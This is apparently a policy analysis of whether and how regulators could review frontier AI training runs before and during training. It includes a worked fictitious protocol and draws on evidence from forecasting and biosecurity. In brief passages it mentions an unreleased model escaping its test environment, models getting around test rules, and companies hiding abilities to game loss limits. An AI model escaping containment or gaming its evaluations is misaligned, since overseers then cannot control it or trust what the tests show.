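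Grinbaum and Adomaitis conclude that research on large language models in general should count as dual use research of concern (DURC). This makes the categories too broad to be a good trigger for requiring outside approval. The biology policies also used a list of agents to narrow their scope. Grinbaum and Adomaitis have no equivalent list, so a student's small language model could fall into the same category as a frontier run.

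However, they do not want a rigid approval system. They recommend standard tests, independent attempts to make the model misbehave, and publication of the results, and would accept self-regulation. They also admit that the framework lacks "teeth", partly because private companies fund most of the work. The adapted categories could still give reviewers useful questions about misuse.

### Review committees and company ethics boards

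Other proposals would create an AI research review committee, or an ethics board within a company. Either could examine a planned run without a new law. A committee at a university or shared by several companies would resemble a human subjects board with a broader scope. A company board could stop a run only if the company's governing documents gave it that power.

The main danger is that a company can write those documents to suit itself. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that AI companies need more separation of powers than ordinary firms. He cites Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, and wants the industry to explore stronger structures. A board would be more convincing if managers could not dismiss its members or change its powers after an unwelcome decision.

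### Review for a model's own sake

All these designs are meant to protect people. Under a proposal on an online forum, reviewers would instead examine experiments on AI systems that might have moral standing, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake.

Animal research offers a precedent, because animals cannot consent either. American institutions that do federally funded animal research must have committees approve the experiments. The committees ask whether researchers could use fewer animals, cause less pain or avoid using animals altogether. A committee for AI could ask similar questions about a test that repeatedly threatens a model with deletion. It might recommend running the test on fewer copies, or keeping the model's weights afterwards so that shutting the model down would be reversible.

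It is hard to know what harms a model. A vet can recognise pain in a dog from its behaviour and body, but a model's behaviour is less reliable evidence, because a model trained on human writing can describe pain without necessarily feeling any, and further training can stop it from complaining. A criterion such as "might have moral standing" could therefore trigger review of every experiment or none, depending on the reviewers' philosophical views.

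A committee with a veto could block harsh model tests that protect the public. Until there is better evidence, a committee that advises researchers and records what they do to models seems more reasonable than one that can refuse experiments. It could offer little advice on whether to start pretraining, since the model would not yet exist.

### Amodei's proposals and simpler limits

In June, Amodei proposed outside testing of models above a compute threshold. The tests would cover dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other dangers. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse a model's release, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft, but this power would not cover training.

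By November, new principles quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) called for companies to complete a risk assessment each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. The government could block either activity if it presented "an unacceptable risk to the public", and would have to follow a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland expects disputes over these judgments anyway, but prefers this to trusting companies to weigh the public's interests against their own.

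Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out several alternatives, including a temporary pause. One rule would require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power for serving customers and 25% for safety research they publish, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Another would bar companies from using models less than nine months old in AI research.

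Under the group's most ambitious option, several outside assessors would estimate the risk from a company's work as a whole. The government might require each company to keep its existential risk, the chance that its work causes human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, below 1% a month. The group acknowledges that this limit is extremely loose. If three companies each stayed at 1% for a year and the risks were independent, the combined chance of disaster would be about 30%.

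The table compares the main designs.

| Design | Trigger | Reviewer | Power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | A planned run above 10^26 operations | Outside assessors, later a regulator | Can refuse the run in the final stage |
| Drug-style approval, described by Carpenter | A new product | A government regulator | Can refuse release on the basis of required tests |
| Grinbaum and Adomaitis | Research in the adapted DURC categories | Possibly the industry itself, with independent testers | None specified |
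| Review committee or ethics board | Projects named in its rules | Members of the committee or board | Depends on its rules |
| Amodei, June 2026 | A model above a compute threshold | A government agency or authorised private testers | Government can block or reverse release |
| Amodei, November 2026 | The start of training or internal deployment | The company, with outside testers and evaluators | Government can block training, internal use or release |
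| AI Futures Project, risk limit | A frontier company's continuing work | Several outside assessors | Government can enforce a maximum risk |

### Product development and research

A developer can object that a training run is product development and so falls outside research ethics. This is a fair objection to applying the Common Rule.

A training run can need outside approval even if it is commercial work rather than research. A company that launches a satellite for profit still needs permission because the rocket could fall on someone. Similarly, the danger of a training run does not depend on whether the company calls it research. The distinction does affect the criteria for approval, however. Rules about informed consent and the fair selection of subjects would do little to help someone decide whether a model's weights were secure.

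### Why a check before release comes too late

Another objection is that there is no model to test before training, and the government can test it before release instead. Waiting until then would work if a model could do harm only after release.

A thief who copied a checkpoint during training could use the model without a release check. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs or dishonest employees. Security may have improved since, but in November 2026 Anthropic still thought its security was not good enough for its next model.

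Westover (2026) adds in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that thieves could steal a company's training methods and use them to build a dangerous model. No test of the company's own model would reveal this risk.

A model can also do harm while only the company's staff are using it, because a hidden flaw could spread into the software it writes or the successor it helps train. A check before public release would have come too late to stop an unreleased OpenAI model from escaping its test environment in 2026. Westover also points out that if the government blocks only releases, companies have an incentive to keep their most capable models private, which leaves the public less aware of what AI can do.

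Release checks are therefore not enough. But these arguments mostly support inspecting security before pretraining and testing the model before staff use it widely. They do not prove that a regulator should block a run from starting because of abilities it expects the model to have.

### Competition from abroad

Delay could let developers in other countries, especially China, take the lead. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at roughly four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, because Chinese developers learn from American models and methods. The group wants a slowdown, so others may reasonably doubt these figures.

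Even on a less favourable estimate, a short review need not use up much of the lead. Companies could prepare the risk assessment during their small test runs, and a 30-day review might then add no delay. Lifland also estimates that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because research continued in the meantime, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. If that is roughly right, the delay is a weak argument either for or against a review, so a review has to improve the run to be worthwhile.

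Lifland estimates that keeping each new model out of AI research for 14 days would delay the full automation of that research by two weeks, and that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. Both estimates depend on applying the wait consistently.

Poor security also weakens the argument for speed. If China can steal a model soon after an American company trains it, finishing sooner gives the United States little lead. Belfield would also allow chip exports only to countries that had adopted certified rules of their own, though this would need broad international agreement.

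The objection is much stronger against a review with no end date. The pause on gain-of-function funding was supposed to last about a year but lasted three. An AI regulator would need a firm deadline, and the law would have to specify whether the training run could start if the regulator missed it. Lifland thinks making AI safe will take many years, and no domestic review could delay training that long without international cooperation.

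### Large companies, start-ups and capture

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, argues that rules written for large companies will hurt small ones. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his criticism of a draft bill with a threshold of 10^25 operations. Sacks attributes the draft to Anthropic and says it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

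A rough calculation supports his point. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second, reaching 10^25 operations takes about 7 million chip-hours. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, that is about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. Preparing a long safety case could be a serious burden for a company of that size but hardly noticeable for Anthropic. Legislators can address this by adding a spending test or requiring only a brief notification from smaller developers, so his objection applies more to a badly chosen trigger than to review itself.

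*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on an approval system. In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks described fears about AI as "becoming a panic". In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wants both liability and regulation, and thinks a company that follows the rules should still be liable if it was careless. Amodei's position seems better, since liability alone is a weak deterrent to the largest disasters.

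Companies can also influence the reviewers, a problem known as regulatory capture. Westover expects assessors to face strong commercial pressure to approve models, with no agreed method to help them resist it. Companies might then continue dangerous work "with a stamp of approval". Coast IRB, a commercial board, approved a fictitious surgical product, which shows that this can happen even in a field with decades of experience.

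A government could also abuse its discretion by refusing runs at a company it disliked. Fixed limits on computing power are safer in this respect because they apply equally to all companies and are easier to check. A system that relies on judgment would need published reasons, a right of appeal and more than one assessor. These risks do not make self-regulation a better choice. Karpf, who distrusts Amodei's motives, calls the present race between largely unregulated companies "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes".

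### Experts and trade secrets

Review also requires people who understand frontier training and do not work for the companies. Carpenter notes that American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Reviewing frontier training runs would take far fewer people. If ten companies each started two runs a year, and ten reviewers spent two months on each run, about 33 full-time reviewers would be enough. Hiring them would be difficult, given what AI companies pay, but possible.

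A lack of knowledge is harder to fix than a lack of staff. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. If so, a regulator that demanded proof of safety would have to refuse every training run for such a model, while one that accepted a weaker argument might approve almost all of them. This is a decisive objection to treating approval as a guarantee of safety, but a much weaker objection to checking specific precautions, such as whether the company has protected the model's weights or decided in advance which test results would make it stop.

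Trade secrets are a smaller problem. Outside evaluators from METR already work inside Anthropic, and confidentiality rules can restrict what they tell others. The AI Futures Project suggests using AI systems for some audits, because a company could erase the systems' memory afterwards. The public might still see little of the evidence, as with METR's redacted report. But a regulator could publish the precautions it required and the reasons for its decision without revealing how the company trained the model.

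### The antitrust suit

Developers could try to avoid government review by agreeing on limits among themselves, but such an agreement might be illegal. On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers across the country (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

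The plaintiffs claim that the companies formed an agreement largely in public on September 12. Amodei published his first essay on slowing AI development that day, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably. The plaintiffs argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to start work.

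Public statements of support are fairly weak evidence of a binding agreement. But competitors that agreed to slow the improvement of their products could have an antitrust problem, even if their motive was safety. The antitrust risk would be particularly high for a shared industry committee that let companies vote on a rival's training run.

The suit is much less of a threat to review by a government agency. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warns that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety.

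## What reviewers could check in one training run

Suppose a company plans to train a model, M, with 8 × 10^25 operations, just below the American threshold of 10^26. The company, the model and all the figures in the plan are fictitious. Before training, the company might submit a protocol like this:

1. Size: M has 300 billion weights, all active, and learns from 40 trillion tokens. Pretraining takes 7.2 × 10^25 operations and post-training 0.8 × 10^25.
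2. Budget: $300 million. Small test runs cost $100 million, pretraining $100 million, post-training $50 million, and data, contractors, security and testing $50 million.
3. Schedule: 12 weeks of preparation, 12 weeks of pretraining on 25,000 chips, six weeks of post-training, and four weeks of testing with limited internal use. Release follows in week 35.
4. Data: web pages, books, code and users' conversations. Software removes names and account details from the conversations, and a filter removes laboratory methods for dangerous pathogens.
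5. Security: the weights stay in one computing cluster, which can send out at most 10 gigabytes a day. An outside team tries to break in before pretraining.
6. Workers and testers: 400 contractors grade answers. None spends more than two hours a day on disturbing material, and all may report problems to the reviewer despite their confidentiality agreements.
7. Forecasts: the loss after pretraining, to within 0.02, and the finished model's scores on tests in biology, cybersecurity and AI research.
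8. Checkpoint tests: staff test a copy of M after 10, 21, 42 and 83 days of pretraining. The computation doubles between one test and the next.
9. Stopping: engineers pause the run if the loss misses the forecast by more than 0.02, if a biology or cybersecurity score passes a stated limit, or if anyone copies the weights without permission.
10. Internal use: for 14 days after post-training, only 50 testers use M, on isolated computers. Nobody uses it to develop the next model until the reviewer has seen the results.

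A reviewer can check a training run's size and most of its budget with simple arithmetic. Pretraining a model with 3 × 10^11 parameters on 4 × 10^13 tokens takes 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 operations. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 25,000 chips need 2,000 hours, or 83 days. At $2 an hour per chip, that costs $100 million.

But the plan could change, and 23 more days of computing would take M past 10^26. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) want companies to disclose regularly how they divide their computing power, and an independent auditor to verify the figures. Such an audit could reveal that the run had grown.

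### Personal and hazardous data

Reviewers can get fairly good evidence about the data before training, because the data already exists. Software can search the conversations for names and phone numbers, though it may miss someone who mentions a rare illness and a job in a small town. Nobody can tell at this stage which passages M will memorise. Once there is a checkpoint, testers can give it the first half of a private message and see whether it produces the rest.

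Reading a sample would not show that the hazardous material is gone. If documents average 1,000 tokens, M's data contains 40 billion documents. A reviewer who read 3,000 at random and found nothing hazardous could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 was hazardous, but almost 40 million hazardous documents could still remain.

Automatic filters can process all the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on filtered or unfiltered data. Their strictest filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list connected with biological threats, about one document in 12. A gentler version, used in the last phase of training, passed these documents to a small AI classifier and restored those it classified as harmless.

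The filtered models did poorly on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, but kept their general abilities. One sample question concerns the mutations that appeared when H5N1 spread through the air between mammals, the subject of the ferret experiments. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected only by post-training methods.

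Filtering did not stop a model from using dangerous information that someone put in the prompt. No defence in the study withstood an attack that combined such prompts with further training. This would matter for M if it could search the web.

The study is good evidence for small models, but training M would take about 3,000 times as much computation. A larger model might infer some of the missing material from ordinary biology, and only tests on M could show whether it had. The time filtering takes is not a good reason to skip it. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data in about a day and a half on 80 chips, and at that rate M's data would take about eight hours on the company's 25,000 chips.

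Data can also pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned, so a clean data set does not guarantee good behaviour.

### Security, workers and internal rules

Security is the easiest of the main safeguards to test in advance. At two bytes per weight, M takes up 600 gigabytes. A thief could copy it in eight minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, but the limit of 10 gigabytes a day would stretch that to 60 days. The outside team can test the limit with a dummy file of the same size before any real weights exist. The limit would not protect the company's training code, which is small enough to copy out in one day, or stop an employee from carrying data out on a disk. It would be encouraging if the team failed to break in, but a government's hackers might have more time and skill.

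To check how data workers are treated, a reviewer can read their contracts and pay records and interview people who worked on the company's last model. Those workers' accounts are better evidence than the company's promise of a two-hour limit. During the run, the reviewer could check the grading software's logs to see whether the company kept that promise.

A reviewer can also check that the software enforcing the rules for internal use works, for example by having an employee who is not among the 50 testers try to open a stand-in model. But nobody can check beforehand whether M itself would try to escape the isolated computers.

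The conditions for stopping need to be precise. A reviewer can enforce a numerical limit, but "We will pause if serious concerns arise" leaves the decision entirely to the company.

Even a numerical limit can fail if a company manipulates the number. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss on ordinary text would be infinite, so it would never fall below the minimum loss allowed. They expect auditors to catch such an obvious trick but worry about subtler ones. Auditors would have to read the training algorithms and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

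Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities involved in AI research are also getting harder to measure. A limit on test scores is useless if the test is too easy to distinguish a strong model from a dangerous one.

### Why loss is easier to forecast than a dangerous skill

The company forecasts M's loss by fitting the curve L(C) = E + A·C^(−b) to its test runs. Suppose the largest test run used 10^23 operations and pretraining will use 720 times as many. If the engineers estimate b at 0.05, they will forecast that the removable part of the loss, A·C^(−b), shrinks by 28%. If b is really 0.045, it will shrink by 26%. Their estimate of b would be off by about a tenth, but their forecast of the removable loss would be only about 3% too low.

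Recent studies mostly support such forecasts, with some conditions. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) found that the loss curves of models of different sizes follow a single curve after a simple adjustment, provided engineers choose the training settings by a particular recipe. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that the usual scaling laws hold even for models with 4 million weights. But they had to try 256 combinations of settings at each size to get an accurate law, and with four combinations they saw none. They also warn that small errors build up when engineers extend the curve. A reviewer should therefore ask how many settings the company tried.

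Loss is regular partly because it averages a huge number of predictions, most of them about ordinary text. This average can hide a dangerous skill. If one token in 100,000 concerns laboratory work with viruses, and M's loss on those tokens falls by 1, its average loss falls by only 0.00001.

Many skills also require a model to get a long series of steps right. Suppose a cyberattack has 20 steps. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time will complete the attack less than once in 1,000 attempts, since 0.7^20 is about 0.0008. It will succeed 12% of the time if it gets each step right 90% of the time, and 36% of the time if that rate is 95%. Small models may fail every attempt, which gives engineers nothing to extrapolate from. Forecasting each step separately would help if the steps were known and independent, but an attacker might find a shorter route.

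Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined earlier results on 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39%. On other tasks, scores jumped, moved erratically or got worse as models improved. Changing the text used to measure loss could reverse which training data looked better.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) gives more reason for optimism. It reports that, across 130 experiments, scores on 12 popular tests could be predicted directly from the amount of training computation. This suggests that careful, consistent experiments can make skills more predictable. But the tests covered subjects such as general knowledge, mathematics and coding, and M's pretraining would take about 2,000 times as much computation as the largest model in the study.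 A biology test that small models fail completely would be much harder to forecast.

Test runs can also mislead engineers about a training method. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses methods that help little or even do harm in small runs but become valuable in large ones. If M's design included such a method, engineers could underestimate its effect from the small runs.

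Post-training adds more uncertainty. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports figures that Kaplan used to show this. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss after pretraining, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they were released almost three years apart. An accurate forecast of M's loss would therefore be of little help in predicting what M could do after six weeks of post-training.

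Forecasters can instead extrapolate from the abilities of earlier models. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) describes a method that predicts a general measure of ability, then uses it to predict a particular test score. According to Apollo Research's *All Science Papers*, the researchers checked their methods against 38 existing models and made forecasts for tests that included cybersecurity. But their forecasts were for the best AI agent at a given date, which is different from predicting one company's next model.

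Trends over time can also change. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. A reviewer extending the old trend would have badly underestimated how far the new models' pretraining loss would fall. For M, the reviewer could rely on the loss forecast if the test runs were sound, but should ask for a wide range on the forecast for each dangerous skill and set the stopping limits well below the level that would cause alarm.

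### The trial with biology novices

A model that scores high on a biology test may not help a beginner in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that modelled how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without safety classifiers.

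Four people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task. From the combined results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

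AI models had already beaten experts on some written biology tests, so the trial is a good reason not to treat a test score as proof of danger. The trial is weaker evidence that AI was safe, since only nine people finished the core tasks. A trial would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in completion from 6% to 12%. The models are also more than a year old, and M might be much more helpful.

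A trial of M cannot start until M exists, and the schedule allows only four weeks for testing. Hong and colleagues needed eight weeks in the laboratory and published their results almost six months after the last session. The company could run a trial with its previous model during the 12 weeks of preparation. It could then compare M with that model on the early steps, where beginners' progress shows sooner.

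### Four existing reviewers

Suppose the company pays a university to run a novice trial with M. The university receives NIH money and applies the Common Rule to the trial. The company sends the whole protocol to four reviewers that already exist in some form. The table shows what each could decide.

| Reviewer | Part it could examine | What it could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Human subjects board (IRB) | The trial, and perhaps research on conversations whose users are still identifiable | Approve the trial, require changes or refuse it |
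| University biosafety committee | Laboratory work in the trial that involves modified organisms | Set the containment level or refuse the work |
| Independent body under the 2026 pathogen policy | Nothing in this protocol | Nothing, though it could later advise against a federal grant to make a dangerous agent that M had designed |
| Stanford's Ethics and Society Review panel | The whole protocol, including misuse and effects on society | Ask for changes or recommend against a grant, if M's funding came from a grant |

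None of the four could stop M's pretraining. The pathogen body has no role because the training is computational and privately funded. The Stanford panel considers the widest range of harms, but it could not bind a company that pays for its own run, and it would need security experts to judge much of the plan.

The two university committees can block the trial but not the training of M. If they refused the trial, perhaps for good reasons, the company could still finish M, with less evidence about whether it helps people make viruses. A review system for frontier training should avoid this by linking its decision on the model to the decision on the experiments that test it.

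### Waits of 14 days, six weeks and 90 days

The table compares M's schedule with Anthropic's six-week delay, its 14-day wait before a new model helps build the next one, and the 90-day maximum that Amodei proposes for that wait. It assumes that all work stops during each delay and that the chips cost $1.2 million a day.

| Wait | Share of the 34 weeks before release | Cost of idle chips |
|---|---|---|
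| 14 days | 6% | $17 million |
| Six weeks | 18% | $50 million |
| 90 days | 38% | $108 million |

These are close to the worst case, because the company could use the chips to serve customers or run more tests. It could also submit its protocol during its 12 weeks of preparation. A 14-day review would fit into the last two weeks. A six-week review would fit if the company applied halfway through, when it had only some of its test results. A 90-day review would not fit even if the company applied on the first day, when it would have no new test runs to base its forecasts on.

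A 14-day ban on using M in AI research after post-training would fit within the four weeks of testing and would not delay release. With a 90-day ban, customers would get M about two months before the company's own researchers could use it to develop the next model. Any rival AI developers among those customers could use M in their research first, unless the ban applied to them too.

Research on algorithms would continue during a wait before pretraining, as it has at Anthropic. If M's pretraining started six weeks late with a better design, M might be more capable than the model described in the original protocol, and the reviewer would need new forecasts.

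### Review at checkpoints

A single approval before pretraining would have to rely on the company's forecasts of M's abilities. With staged review, the reviewer would first approve the data, security and stopping limits, then examine M at the planned checkpoints. According to the Associated Press, Amodei wants to block the training of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Officials could not do this reliably without tests during training.

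Suppose the company forecasts that the finished M will complete 5% of a set of simulated cyberattacks, and sets a stopping limit of 20%. On day 42, M's loss is almost exactly as forecast, but when the testers briefly post-train a copy of the checkpoint, it completes 25% of the attacks. A reviewer who had approved only the original plan might never hear of this. Under staged review, the company would have to pause training, keep the checkpoint, and improve its security or narrow its plans for internal use before resuming.

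The reviewer could also repeat O'Brien and colleagues' attack on the data filter. Training M's checkpoint on 300 million tokens of hazardous text would take only about 5.4 × 10^20 operations, or 23 minutes on 1,000 chips at the speed assumed earlier. The test would need a secure setting because it might produce a more dangerous copy of M.

At the end of pretraining, the reviewer would examine the reinforcement learning tasks. Many of these may not exist when the run begins, so approval given then could not cover them. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. In the last check before wider internal use, the reviewer would examine the finished model with its tools, including whether it tried to get around the rules of the test.

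Checkpoint tests can still miss a dangerous skill, because an unfinished model usually performs worse than it will after the final phase of training, and because M might gain the skill between day 42 and day 83. Stopping limits should allow for this, and the reviewer could add a test around day 60. Refusing also gets harder as the company spends more. By day 83, test runs and pretraining would have cost $200 million, so it matters that the reviewer and the company agreed on the limits at the start.

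If all work stopped during each review, four 14-day reviews would add eight weeks to the schedule, and four 90-day reviews would add almost a year. To avoid these delays, training could continue during a checkpoint review unless M had passed a limit. A 14-day review that began on day 42 would end on day 56, with a third of pretraining left.
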